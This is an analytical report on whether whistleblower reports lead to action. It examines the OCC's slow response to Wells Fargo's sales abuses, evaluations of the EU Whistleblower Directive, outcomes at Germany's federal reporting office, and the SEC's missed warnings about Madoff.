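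The OCC reviewers found no evidence that examiners then asked the bank to analyse the risk or looked for the cause themselves. The examiners did return to the subject several times:

- **March 2010:** They told the bank to build a company-wide system for managing complaints. The new process did not cover whistleblower reports. The OCC closed this demand in 2013 before the bank had fully met it.
- **July 2010:** They reviewed the EthicsLine's procedures and 14 of its reports, covering all types of case, and found the handling satisfactory. The bank had received 1,783 EthicsLine reports in the second quarter alone.
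- **September 2010:** They wrote that they knew of no assessment of the risks created by the goal of eight products per household.
- **2011:** They dropped a planned review of the whistleblower process because they had covered it the year before. They also replaced a 66-day review of pay below executive level with a 20-day review of how the bank audited pay.
- **2013:** They examined the Community Bank for unfair practices without testing any of the employees' allegations, and found nothing in the pay scheme that would encourage egregious selling.

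This evidence supports the reassurance hypothesis because an outsider checked that the hotline ran properly and then treated that result as a reason not to look again. However, nothing in the record suggests that the bank created the EthicsLine to provide such reassurance, and its investigators worked on the cases in earnest.

The examiners gave the Treasury OIG several reasons for not acting sooner. They said that banks do not fail because of deposit accounts, that they had more urgent work and too few staff after the financial crisis, and that Tolstedt's explanation had seemed reasonable and unrehearsed. These reasons help explain why nobody began a large examination in 2010, but they are less convincing as an excuse for not asking the bank to explain its own figures in writing, which would have taken the OCC little effort.

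Insiders also went directly to the OCC. From March 2012 to September 2016, its complaints unit passed 14 whistleblower cases about the bank's sales practices to the supervisors. The reviewers found no documentation for eight of these cases in the supervisors' filing system. The inspector general believed that a proper tracking process would have revealed the rise in complaints, but that seems optimistic with only 14 cases in four and a half years. The bank's own reports, which the examiners already had, contained a much stronger signal.

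### What forced the bank to change

On October 3, 2013, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Wells Fargo had fired about 30 employees in the Los Angeles area for opening accounts that were never used and for trying to manipulate customer surveys. A longer article in December drew on interviews with 35 current and former employees, including some who described the pressure behind the individual cases.

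The bank lowered its goals a little, and managers finally listed sales practices as a risk for the board. They also paused the automated monitoring for several months. According to the directors' report, the pause was meant to allow time to study the cause, but the OCC alleged that it was meant to limit dismissals. An e-mail from a senior executive that November gives the OCC's account some support, because it described an effort to limit the damage from further dismissals in the hope that the story would not become national. Allegations fell after 2013, perhaps partly because of the lower goals, but a pause in monitoring would also reduce the count.

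The OCC was slow to respond to the articles. Its examiners considered 30 dismissals insignificant at a bank with about 200,000 employees, and scheduled a review for the next fiscal year. The review began in February 2015. On May 4 the City of Los Angeles sued the bank, and the examiners immediately opened a wider inquiry. By the end of June they had issued five formal demands for correction. In a 2020 agreement with the Justice Department, the bank admitted that Community Bank leaders had played down the sales pressure and the size of the problem during the 2015 examinations.

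On September 8, 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million: $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles, and $35 million to the OCC. It abolished the sales goals on October 1. The delay depends on which warning one counts from:

| Warning | Date | Time until the goals ended |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators notice a rise in cases | 2002 | About 14 years |
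| Internal report recommends cutting or dropping the goals | August 2004 | 12 years |
| OCC examiners raise the 700 complaints | January 2010 | 6 years 8 months |
| First *Los Angeles Times* article | October 2013 | 3 years |
| City lawsuit | May 2015 | 17 months |

Twelve years is the fairest measure of the bank's delay, because the 2004 report identified both the cause and the remedy that the bank eventually adopted. The OCC's delay should be counted from January 2010.

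Penalties for individuals took longer still. In January 2025 the OCC fined three former risk and audit executives a total of $18.5 million, according to MLex's *US OCC fines three ex-Wells Fargo execs $18.5 million* (2025). The OCC (2025) announced that eight other former executives had already settled for about $43.2 million.

Since 2017 a single office at the OCC has recorded and tracked every whistleblower case, and examiners must now analyse the complaints and whistleblower cases at each large bank at least once a year. Such an analysis could have exposed the pattern at Wells Fargo in 2010, but it would have helped only if the examiners had then acted on it.

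## What evaluations of the EU Whistleblower Directive have found

Most of the Wells Fargo employees who reported false accounts told the bank itself, and the bank alone decided what their reports meant. The European Union has tried to prevent this with a directive, adopted in 2019, that lets insiders report directly to authorities and sets deadlines for employers and authorities to respond. Several bodies have since evaluated the directive, but most of their evidence concerns the wording of national laws or the opinions of people who work with those laws, and very little concerns what happened to reports.

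### What the Directive requires

A directive requires each member state to pass its own law to achieve a common result, a step called transposition. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gave states until December 17, 2021 to do this, and two more years for the rules on private employers with 50 to 249 workers.

According to the European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), every private organisation with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, and every member state must name authorities to run external ones. Insiders may choose freely between the two. They can go straight to the public only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public interest or a risk that someone will destroy the evidence.

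The recipient must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within three months. In justified cases an authority can take up to six months, according to EUbusiness. The deadlines apply only to these replies, so a recipient can meet them while the problem continues.

The Directive also bans retaliation. Insiders qualify for protection if they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true, whatever their motives. An employer who dismisses someone who has made a report must prove that the dismissal was unrelated to the report.

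The Directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law in specified areas, including product safety, transport safety, the environment and financial services. The EU has since extended it to cover breaches of its law on artificial intelligence. Unlike the American rule for listed companies, the Directive would probably cover the technician's report of falsified brake tests. Most member states have gone beyond the Directive's minimum requirements. French law, for example, protects reports of a threat to the public interest even if nobody has broken a law.

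### What member states must count

Article 27 of the Directive requires each state to send the Commission annual statistics on external reports. They cover the number of reports authorities received, the number of investigations and proceedings that followed, and the outcomes. States must also send figures for the financial damage and the sums recovered, where authorities have worked them out. With complete figures, a researcher could trace how many reports drop out between receipt and outcome in 27 countries.

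However, states have to submit these statistics only "if they are available at a central level". A state whose reports are spread across dozens of authorities can comply without submitting anything if it never adds them up, so the states with the poorest records have the least to disclose. Article 27 also leaves out internal reports, although the Directive encourages insiders to try internal channels first. The financial figures suit fraud better than physical danger, since an authority that stopped the sale of faulty brakes might have no money to recover. The article does not require anyone to publish the statistics, and the Commission must publish only its own reports on the Directive.

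The Estonian government told the Commission that nobody had reported a case under its new whistleblower law by July 2025, ten months after the law took effect, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *No Whistleblower Cases Highlighted in EU Report*. Every public authority and municipality in Estonia can receive reports. The national total of zero is hard to interpret, because insiders may have stayed silent, officials may not have recognised reports as whistleblowing, or nobody may have collected the numbers.

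States can choose to do better. Slovenia requires both organisations with internal channels and the external authorities to send data on all the previous year's reports to its anti-corruption commission, the Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije, by March 1, according to the commission's notice *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*.

### Evaluations of the legal texts

The Commission's July 2024 report checked whether national laws matched the Directive. It covered states that had declared their transposition complete by December 17, 2023. The Commission did not examine how the laws worked in practice, because they were too new and it had no meaningful information.

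Many of the faults it found could stop a report from reaching someone able to act:

- Several states wrongly make insiders report internally first, or allow direct external reports only in certain circumstances.
- Most states mis-transposed some part of the rules on internal procedures, such as the duty to follow up diligently or the deadline for acknowledgement.
- About half got wrong the duties of an authority that receives a report outside its powers. It should pass the report on securely and within a reasonable time, and promptly tell the insider.
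- Several left out key parts of the definition of reportable information, such as reasonable suspicions or breaches that are "very likely to occur".

The last fault matters most for the warning hypothesis, because a report that a breach is about to happen gives the recipient the best chance of preventing harm. In some of these states, the law may not protect the person who makes such a report.

The Commission has enforced the Directive's deadline much more firmly than its content. It opened proceedings against 24 states for late transposition, and the EU's Court of Justice imposed financial penalties on six. But by April 2026 the Commission had taken no action over faults in the laws themselves, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). Lateness is easier to prove than a failure of diligent follow-up, which requires a close reading of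 national law. Meyer and Rowan expected outside bodies to avoid this kind of inspection.

Two campaigning organisations, the Government Accountability Project and the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN), have compared the laws more systematically. The Government Accountability Project's *Raising the Floor* scored all 27 national frameworks, as they stood at the end of 2025, against 20 standards. A law earned one point for substantially meeting a standard, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing for failing. Experts on most of the countries then reviewed the results.

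The average was 14.2 out of 20, and no country scored below 10. In an earlier 2018 study, the 13 member states that already had comprehensive laws scored between 1 and 16. The Directive has clearly improved the law on paper. National laws earned 94.4 percent of the available points for the range of people they protect and 90.7 percent for the kinds of retaliation they prohibit.

Countries scored much worse on the rules for what happens after an employer retaliates. They earned half the available points for full compensation, and 14 countries scored zero on the rule that employers must prove their innocence. In some countries an employer can win by showing "justified reasons" for a dismissal, even if it found those reasons by investigating the insider after the report.

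The lowest score, 14.8 percent, was for protecting reports that people make as part of their normal duties. In most states the law protects such reports only if they go through the prescribed channels. A safety engineer who puts a warning in a routine memo to a manager may therefore have no protection. Wells Fargo's most useful internal warning was a report of this kind, made in 2004 by an investigator who blamed the bank's sales goals.

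The two evaluations seem to disagree about follow-up. The Commission found errors in most states' rules on internal procedures, while the Government Accountability Project gave the laws a score of 88.9 percent for requiring acknowledgement, investigation and feedback. The results differ partly because some states amended their laws between the two studies. The Government Accountability Project also ignored minor omissions if a law broadly achieved its purpose, whereas the Commission checked each element. A high score therefore does not show that a law contains every duty in the Directive.

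The Government Accountability Project's ranking does not show whether anyone performs the duties set out in the laws. The organisation says it assessed what the laws could achieve as designed and did not measure reporting behaviour or case outcomes, so the ranking is a poor guide to which channels work. Germany has channels and is one of the few countries where the public can see what became of reports to a federal office, but it came last because of weak rules on proof and compensation. Romania tied with Cyprus for first at 18 points, but Romanian groups describe serious trouble at the admissibility step.

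That account of Romania comes from the *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* by the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, trade unions and civil society. Romanian civil-society groups told the committee that their law has a complex definition of a breach and a long annex of legal acts, and that some authorities advised organisations to focus on the annex. As a result, a minor administrative irregularity could clearly qualify as a breach, but possible corruption seemed doubtful because the annex does not list the criminal code. Romanian authorities considered the law's scope appropriate.

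### What is known about actual reports

*How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), a study by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, examined how national systems were working in practice. It found fragmented, under-resourced authorities that struggle to prevent retaliation. Nineteen national experts contributed, drawing on court cases, monitoring by civil-society groups and the performance of authorities. According to Nowers's (2026) summary, *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, the study found that authorities were processing few formally recognised whistleblowing reports. It suggested that few people know about the system, that authorities interpret the law narrowly and that insiders have trouble getting advice.

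These explanations point to different failures. Few reports arrive if insiders don't know about a channel, but many may arrive and be ruled inadmissible if officials read the law narrowly. Better statistics could distinguish the two, but Transparency International complains in *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* that countries do not collect and publish data on cases and their outcomes. The finding that there are few recognised reports is therefore plausible but imprecise.

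Other evidence suggests that reporting is growing. Respondents to the EESC's survey said that France's anti-corruption agency recorded a 180 percent rise in reports in 2024 and that external reports in Romania nearly doubled. Latvia had 409 submissions that year, 4 percent more than in 2023. But when there are few reports to begin with, a small increase can be a large percentage rise. All these figures also measure only reports received, not how many led to an investigation or a correction.

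Denmark has the same problem. Its Data Protection Agency runs a National Whistleblower Scheme, which it advertised in three trade journals in 2023 and relaunched with a clearer description of its broad mandate. Reports rose significantly in 2024, which the agency attributed to greater public awareness. This suggests that publicity can bring in reports that would otherwise not be made, but it doesn't show what happened to the reports once the agency received them.

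Internal channels seem to be used much less in Denmark. Danish authorities told the EESC that many employers, especially public ones, had spent heavily on compliance teams that often receive very few reports. Danish civil-society groups described cases in healthcare, local government and companies where internal channels failed to deal with systemic problems and press coverage eventually forced a correction, as it did at Wells Fargo. They also complained that some authorities remove names from their decisions on misconduct, so the public cannot identify repeat offenders. All these accounts are impressions, and the EESC did not check individual cases.

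### What the authorities can do, and what they know

NEIWA, a network of European authorities that receive external whistleblower reports, surveyed its own members. *Results of the Working group on Whistleblower's reports* (2025) presents answers from 28 of the network's 32 members, a few of which are outside the EU. NEIWA sent out the questionnaire in December 2024 and received replies until mid-April 2025.

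Sixteen of the 28 authorities, or 57 percent, both receive reports and investigate the alleged wrongdoing. Four only receive them, and the others have mixed roles. Poland's ombudsman, for example, makes a preliminary check and forwards each report to the appropriate public body. Only 39 percent of the authorities can impose sanctions for the wrongdoing itself.

An authority can be useful without having every power, since a specialist regulator may investigate brakes better than an ombudsman could. But a report can be lost each time it is transferred, and the office that first received it may never learn the result, which makes the Commission's finding about faulty transfer rules more serious. Information may not be shared even within a single authority. One member told NEIWA that its support and investigation teams could not share information, so insiders had to present their case twice.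 That authority now lets the teams share information if the insider agrees in writing.

Only nine authorities in the survey could say what share of their anonymous reports led to an investigation. Anonymous reports made up more than 40 percent of all reports at eight of the authorities surveyed. An authority that does not know how many of its anonymous reports it investigated cannot tell whether it is dismissing them too readily.

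NEIWA concluded from the nine answers that investigations were much more common where authorities could send questions to an anonymous reporter. The sample is small, and authorities with better technology may also have more investigators. But follow-up questions plausibly help, because investigators often need a missing date or document before they can proceed. Ireland's police ombudsman told NEIWA that one anonymous report had led to a criminal conviction.

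Transparency International's *Whistleblowing Authorities in Europe* concludes that no country's institutions yet perform all the functions that whistleblowing laws need, including advice, enforcement and data collection. Giving an authority more power does not always solve the problem. In Slovakia, a 2014 law required employers to get the labour inspectorate's consent before taking employment measures against a protected insider. Critics say that inspectors lacked the employer's inside information, and the system became gridlocked. A 2019 law created a specialised Whistleblower Protection Office, which can inspect how employers treated an insider after a report and whether their internal channels follow the law. Such inspections could find the kind of broken hotline that Soltes found in the United States.

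### Forty opinions on whether reports lead to action

The EESC's study group visited Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania, in person or by video, in February and March 2026, and 40 organisations from those countries completed its questionnaire. Asked whether whistleblower reports in their country regularly led to investigations, disciplinary measures or corrective action, 19 organisations said yes, 4 said no and 17 were unsure.

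The answers varied by country. Five of 8 respondents in Italy said yes, as did 4 of 7 in Latvia, 5 of 9 in France and 5 of 12 in Denmark. None of the 4 respondents in Romania said yes, but 3 of them were unsure. With so few organisations in each country, one or two different answers could change how the countries rank.

The result gives modest support to the view that reports have consequences, since respondents with an opinion said yes nearly five times as often as no. But the question combined opening an investigation with correcting the problem, and a channel can do the first without the second. Thirteen of the 40 respondents were public authorities, some of which may have been judging their own work. Fourteen respondents reported no experience of whistleblowing cases since their country adopted the Directive, so the high number of unsure answers is not surprising. It is still striking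 that so many organisations chosen for their knowledge of the subject could not say whether reports lead to anything.

In *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, a summary of findings, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) calls on governments to collect and publish data on procedures, outcomes and follow-up.

### VoiceGuard and "compliance theater"

The harshest evaluation comes from VoiceGuard, an EU-funded project that interviewed 16 whistleblowers in six countries and held discussions with 32 professionals, including lawyers, judges and psychologists. Its *Needs Analysis* concludes that existing legal protection is often "compliance theater", a phrase it attributes to experts in several countries. The experts meant a system that exists on paper but does not work, whether through neglect or by design, an idea that closely resembles symbolic compliance.

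Most of the whistleblowers interviewed said that they had received no acknowledgement, or no active communication afterwards, from the channels they used. One said that a report had disappeared into a "black box". Another had lost access to the organisation's e-mail and other systems, and so could not document the wrongdoing further. One had recordings of superiors discussing how to "crush" the person who had reported. If these accounts are accurate, they show that writing duties into the Directive does not ensure that they are carried out.

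VoiceGuard's findings cannot show how common such failures are. Its partners found the whistleblowers through professional networks, civil-society organisations and legal clinics, and people whose reports got the problem fixed quickly have little reason to contact a legal clinic. VoiceGuard acknowledges that people with unresolved or bad experiences were more likely to take part. The professionals' evidence has a similar bias, because lawyers and psychologists mostly meet insiders whose cases went wrong.

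There is even less evidence on internal channels. Seven of the 16 whistleblowers, all from Bulgaria, Spain or the Czech Republic, relied on external channels or publicity because they did not trust the internal ones. All five in Luxembourg used internal channels, and most were satisfied. VoiceGuard's general conclusion about internal channels therefore depends heavily on what the 32 professionals said.

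VoiceGuard makes a good deal of the contrast with Luxembourg, where 80 percent of respondents felt that recipients had handled their report professionally. That is four people out of five. The other percentages in its questionnaire, which 12 to 14 people answered, also correspond to very small numbers:

| Respondents who agreed | Luxembourg | Four other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients handled the report professionally | 4 of 5 | 1 of 8 |
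| The report led to concrete changes | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| They felt protected from retaliation | 3 of 5 | 1 of 8 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, even with 13 people. But the respondents were not a random sample, and the five from Luxembourg may have had unusually good employers or simpler cases. VoiceGuard also tried and failed to hold an expert discussion in Luxembourg, so it has no professionals' views to compare with the respondents' accounts. It infers that local cultural resistance explains the failures elsewhere, but five satisfied people are far too little evidence for that.

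The table also suggests that formal channels can do more than reassure. Seven of the 13 respondents said that their report had led to concrete changes, a surprisingly high share for a group in which bad experiences are probably overrepresented. Only four of those seven felt protected from retaliation. Evaluations that concentrate on protection, as most of these do, may therefore miss some channels that get organisations to act on warnings but leave the insider exposed.

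The three evaluations that civil-society groups published in early 2026 are also not entirely independent. Nowers writes that they all find good rules on who is covered but poor remedies and support. But many of the same national experts worked on both the Transparency International study and the scoring of the laws. Nowers contributed to the first and reviewed the Irish assessment for the second. The agreement is useful evidence about the laws, which these experts know in detail, but weaker evidence about outcomes, which none of the three evaluations could count.

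### The Commission's overdue evaluation

Under Article 27, the Commission had to report on the Directive's impact by December 17, 2025, but it missed that date. It began consulting the public in August 2025. According to *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026), it ran an online questionnaire from January 28 to April 22, 2026. The evaluation was still under way at the end of April, and Nowers expected the final report by the end of the year.

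The Commission's report must take into account member states' annual statistics, so gaps in those statistics will limit what the Commission can conclude about outcomes. It could fill some of the gaps by following a sample of whistleblower reports through several national authorities, from receipt to correction or dismissal, whereas more consultation would mainly add opinions.

The evaluation could also lead to a revision of the Directive. Civil-society groups fear that a revision would weaken it because of the EU's drive to cut administrative burdens, and Transparency International wants governments to fix national laws and practice instead of reopening the text. But the condition that lets states send no statistics is in the Directive itself. Leaving the text alone would preserve that condition, and other states would follow Slovenia's example only if they chose to.

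## Germany's federal reporting office and what became of 2,212 reports

Germany's federal reporting office is one European authority where reports can be followed most of the way from receipt to outcome. The office opened in July 2023 under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which transposed the EU Directive into German law. In *Corporate Control Through External Whistleblowing*, the criminologist Kölbel (2026) examined all 2,212 reports the office received in its first 18 months. By the end of February 2025, the office knew of seven cases in which an authority had taken corrective action and none in which a prosecutor had brought charges.

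These figures make the office look somewhat worse than it is, because many of the people who wrote to it were not insiders and many cases were unfinished. But they also show a weakness in its design. The office must keep an insider's identity confidential, and it often cannot do so once it passes the report to someone who can investigate.

### An office that passes reports on

The office is part of the Federal Office of Justice but works independently of it. People can report crimes, offences against certain rules that protect workers, and violations of EU law in specified areas to the office if they learned of them through their work. Two specialised authorities handle reports about financial markets and competition.

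A case handler checks whether each admissible report has substance, by which the office means enough leads for another authority to investigate. If it does, the handler passes it to a public prosecutor or a supervisory authority, such as a labour inspectorate.

The office does not investigate for itself, though by law it can demand information from employers and other authorities. In *Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes*, a longer working paper on the same data, Kölbel (2025) counted only five demands to employers and none to authorities. Handlers made small internet searches for about a tenth of the reports in a sample. Otherwise they relied on what the reporting person told them.

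This arrangement saves insiders from having to find out which of Germany's many authorities is responsible. It also gives them better legal protection, because they can report to the office without trying an internal channel first. Someone who goes straight to the police, a prosecutor or a supervisory authority depends on older case law, which generally protects only people who first tried and failed to get the problem fixed internally. Cautious insiders therefore have a legal reason to choose the office, which cannot investigate, over the authorities that can.

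The detour takes time. In early 2025 the office had 11 full-time posts, fewer than lawmakers had planned for, and handlers often examined a report closely only as the three-month deadline for feedback approached. In the sampled cases with a recorded date, the office took a median of 13 weeks to decide what to do with a report. Urgent cases are handled first, but handlers rarely saw any. Even so, the office missed the feedback deadline in only about 5 percent of cases.

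### From 2,212 reports to seven measures

Kölbel used the office's case records as they stood on February 28, 2025. Confidentiality rules kept Kölbel from seeing the files, so office staff filled in a detailed form on every seventh report, 272 in all. The staff were classifying their own decisions, which could have biased the results in the office's favor, but the results are hardly favorable. Kölbel also interviewed seven case handlers, nearly everyone who did that work.

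| Stage | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 2,212 | |
| Given an initial assessment | 1,896 | 86% of those received |
| First thought punishable | 1,188 | 63% of those assessed |
| Closed or passed on | 1,216 | 55% of those received |
| Passed to a prosecutor (108) or supervisory authority (190) | 298 | 25% of those closed or passed on |
| Known to be under investigation or investigated | 115 | 39% of those passed on |
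| Investigation known to be finished | 50 | 43% of those investigated |
| Known to have led to a measure | 7 | 14% of finished investigations |

All seven measures came from supervisory authorities. Kölbel writes in the article that there were no sanctions, but the working paper records a fine or other penalty in one of the seven cases. The other six led to milder steps, such as an order imposing conditions.

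The 1,216 reports include many that the office never thought punishable, so the rows do not show successive stages for the same set of reports. The sample gives a clearer view because it follows the same reports throughout. Staff first classed 76 of the sampled reports as possible crimes and had dealt with 56 of these by the time of the survey. They had passed half of the 56 to prosecutors or other authorities with the power to act, twice the rate for reports in general. They had taken up 2 with the employer, closed 16 as inadmissible or lacking substance, and closed 10 for other reasons.

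Whistleblowing Monitor's *Empirical Study Reveals Limited Enforcement Impact for Federal External Whistleblowing Office* gives a different total of 342 cases forwarded to "other authorities". In 44 of these, the office contacted the employer, so the correct figure for authorities is 298.

The 44 employer cases may include some of the office's most reliable corrections. Most often, the employer had failed to set up an internal channel or ran one badly, and employers hardly ever ignored the office's request to correct this. But the correction was usually a new or better channel, which does not show that anyone fixed the problems staff might report through it.

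### Who was writing, and about what

The office closed 918 reports without passing them to an authority. Of these, 543 (59 percent) fell outside the scope of the law, and only 122 (13 percent) lacked substance or evidence. The office closed the other 253 for other or unknown reasons.

Of the 543 inadmissible reports, 387 had no qualifying connection with the sender's work. People wrote about their neighbours, for example, or something they had seen online. A whistleblowing office is right to turn such reports away, and it usually tells the sender where to go instead. Excluding all 543 inadmissible reports, the office dealt with 673 and passed on 298, or 44 percent, which is a fairer measure of how it treats insiders than the 25 percent in the table.

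The remaining 156 inadmissible reports came from people with a suitable connection to the organisation, but their subject fell outside the law's scope. Some may have been real warnings. In the sample, for instance, eight reports concerned possible breaches for which the law sets no fine.

Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Novellierung des Hinweisgeberschutzgesetzes* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls for the law to cover serious misconduct that breaks no rule. It also asks lawmakers to review the exclusion of whole fields such as national security. The case handlers understood why people want to report lawful misconduct, but they opposed extending the law to cover it. They argued that when no authority can act against the conduct, the office can only close the case. They already had this difficulty with some consumer-protection reports, which the law lets them accept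 even though no authority can take them on.

The handlers' objection is sound when it comes to correcting problems. A wider law would still protect the insider from retaliation, which has some value even if nobody acts on the report. But to prevent harm, lawmakers would also have to give some authority the power to intervene against dangers that are not yet illegal.

### When confidentiality ends a case

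The office sometimes closes a report even though it is admissible and has substance, because passing it on could expose the insider. A prosecutor who receives a case can require the office to reveal who reported it. The name then goes into the case file, where the company may see it if given access.

Leaving out the name does not always hide who made the report. If only two people at the brake manufacturer could have seen the copied test results, describing those results would point to the technician. The report can also identify the technician if he or she had already complained to a manager.

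Handlers therefore ask insiders whether they accept the risk before passing a report on. Many refuse. Others never reply, because they consider the matter finished once they have sent the report or have become afraid of being identified. Either way, the office weighs the matter's importance against the danger to the insider. It normally closes the case unless the problem is serious and affects other people, or the law requires the office to report it.

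Kölbel could not count these closures, but called them a significant part of the 253 with other or unknown reasons. The working paper shows that 46 of the 253 were withdrawals and 200 had no specific reason recorded. Confidentiality therefore probably accounts for no more than about a fifth of the 918 closures. These figures leave out some dropped reports, because when people drop a report after discussing it with the office, staff may remove it from the count and record it only as a request for advice.

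The office can also rewrite a report to disguise its source, but this may remove details an investigator needs. Handlers said prosecutors were often irritated by such reports and sometimes reluctant to open an investigation, because they expected to question the insider or call them as a witness. In suitable cases, the office has begun to name the organisation a report concerns, because the recipient may otherwise be unable to tell whether the matter falls within its powers.

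Lack of contact with the person reporting seems to be a bigger obstacle than anonymity itself. Kölbel found no significant difference between anonymous and named reports in how often the office passed them on. In July 2024 the office introduced an online channel that lets staff exchange messages with people who report anonymously. The anonymous share of reports rose from 40 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in the second half of 2024, although Kölbel doubts that the new channel explains much of the rise.

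Such a channel helps only if people return to it. The office's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (Externe Meldestelle des Bundes, 2025), describes it as a major challenge that some people send a report and then never read the replies. If the insider doesn't answer, staff cannot tell which details would identify that person, so they often cannot pass the report on.

Kölbel sees little scope for reducing confidentiality and thinks it would be better to give insiders less reason to hide. The law already bans retaliation, but many insiders evidently do not trust the ban. The working paper also suggests reconsidering the exceptions that allow other authorities to obtain an insider's name. Limiting them might persuade more people to let their reports go forward, but it would leave prosecutors with even fewer witnesses.

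### Few reports of grave danger

Handlers told Kölbel that the breaches they dealt with were of low to medium severity and that highly dangerous or harmful ones were very rare. The more serious cases often involved repeated violations of working-time or data-protection rules. In the sample, staff rated only 13 of the 272 reports as highly important to anyone beyond the person reporting.

Of the 2,212 reports, 418 concerned workers' health, safety and working conditions, 34 the environment and 13 transport safety. Because there were so few of the last two kinds, it is hard to tell from the record how the office would handle a warning of disaster.

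Who uses the office may be part of the explanation. Staff could identify the position of 94 sampled employees, and only 5 of them worked at the upper level of their organisation. Senior people are few in any organisation, but they are often the ones who know about the largest risks.

The total is also small for a country with about 92,500 companies of at least 50 employees. The office received 1,802 reports in 2024, or one for every 51 such companies, and some of these reports came from the public sector or from people who were not insiders. Germany's financial regulator alone receives more than 1,000 reports a year. Kölbel considers it implausible that corporate crime is so rare. More likely, insiders stay silent, go directly to the responsible authority or use their company's internal channel.

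### How much the missing outcomes could change the picture

When Kölbel collected the data, 996 reports, or 45 percent, were still open. The office had passed on 13 percent of all reports by then, but 22 percent of the oldest ones, those from 2023 (89 of 410). The overall share should therefore rise as staff work through the open reports.

A larger gap is that prosecutors and supervisory authorities often do not tell the office what they did. Some, such as tax authorities, cannot because they are bound by secrecy. The office did not know whether anyone had opened an investigation for 151 of the 298 reports it passed on. Of the other 147, 115 led to an investigation, or 78 percent. The table's 39 percent, which is 115 of all 298, is therefore a minimum.

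The number of measures is probably too low for the same reason. Supervisory authorities had opened investigations in 67 of the 80 cases where the office knew their decision, and 7 of the 25 investigations known to be finished had led to a measure. If the same rates held for all 190 reports sent to these authorities, about 45 would eventually lead to one. This is a rough estimate from very few cases, but even 45 measures would be only 2 percent of the reports received.

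Missing information is a weaker explanation for the lack of prosecutions. The office knew whether an investigation had begun in 39 of the 41 cases from 2023 that went to prosecutors. Prosecutors had opened 26 investigations and finished 16 of them without bringing charges. Including later cases, they had finished 25 investigations, 22 of which they dropped for lack of evidence.

However, criminal cases commonly end without a charge. Kölbel points out that German prosecutors ended no more than 15.8 percent of all their proceedings in 2024 with a charge or an equivalent decision. At that rate, 25 finished investigations would produce about four such decisions. If every case had the same probability of producing one, the probability of getting none would be only about 1 in 70, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

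But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the office. Prosecutors can drop a weak case faster than they can bring charges in a strong one, so the first 25 cases to finish were probably weaker than the rest. The national figure also includes many simple crimes with an obvious suspect. Disguised facts, unwilling witnesses and the office's low threshold for substance may each have contributed to the lack of evidence, but the data cannot separate these causes.

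Some corrections may also have happened without any formal measure. According to the Externe Meldestelle des Bundes, authorities responsible for workplace safety, the environment, fire safety and food hygiene inspected sites after receiving its reports, and violations stopped as a result. The warning hypothesis predicts this, but the annual report does not give the number of such cases. The law requires the office to publish the numbers of reports received, internal investigations, criminal investigations or court cases, and transfers to other authorities, but not the number of violations corrected. No one knows how many of the corrected violations the authorities would have discovered anyway.

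For 2024, the office reported 71 transfers to prosecutors, 33 criminal investigations that it knew of, 143 transfers to other authorities and 23 internal investigations by the organisations concerned. It had heard of no court cases.

The office received more than 1,400 reports in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as many as in the first half of 2024. Deutscher Bundestag's *Externe Meldestelle legt Jahresbericht für 2025 vor* (2026), a parliamentary notice from November 2026 on the office's annual report, describes another clear rise for 2025 as a whole. The office had attributed the growth in 2024 to increasing trust and awareness. It may be right, but people can trust a channel without knowing how rarely reports to it lead to a measure.

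Kölbel concludes in the article that lawmakers should expect much less of external channels. The working paper is more favorable and describes the office as providing a valuable service by advising insiders, explaining the risks and finding the right authority for them. The handlers also saw this help as their main contribution. But they said many people came expecting the office to investigate and put things right, and were disappointed to learn that it could only pass the report on.

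## Two financial regulators that publish results: the US SEC and the UK FCA

A financial regulator can investigate a report itself and punish the firm, whereas Germany's federal reporting office has to pass its reports on. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, also pays people whose information leads to large penalties. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of nearly 35,000 businesses, does not pay for reports, but it publishes how it used the ones it closed.

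### Markopolos's warnings about Madoff

The SEC had the power to act on reports long before it had a broad programme of paying for them, but it failed to stop the largest known Ponzi scheme. Such a scheme uses money from new clients to pay the supposed profits of earlier ones. Bernard Madoff, a respected New York broker, ran the scheme and confessed to it in December 2008. His clients' statements then showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

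Harry Markopolos, who managed options at a Boston investment firm, had written to the SEC about Madoff in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. He was not an insider. His employer had asked him to design a product that would match Madoff's returns, and he concluded that nobody could earn them honestly. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and to limit the risk with options on a stock index. His profits should have fallen somewhat when the market fell, but they rose almost in a straight line. The strategy would also have needed more index options than existed on the exchange that traded them. The 2005 letter, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs.

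The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, published an investigation of the failure in August 2009. Counting Markopolos's three letters as versions of one complaint, Kotz found that the SEC had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. He found no sign that Madoff had bribed or improperly influenced the staff. The causes were more ordinary:

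- Inexperienced staff looked for lesser offences, such as trading ahead of clients, although the complaints described a Ponzi scheme.
- They caught Madoff contradicting himself and accepted his explanations.
- The lawyers who handled the 2005 letter distrusted Markopolos, who was neither an employee nor an investor, and suspected that he wanted a reward.
- Nobody checked with an independent party that Madoff's trades had taken place. In 2006 he gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that would have held the shares, and he later told Kotz that he had expected this to expose him within days. The investigators never followed it up.

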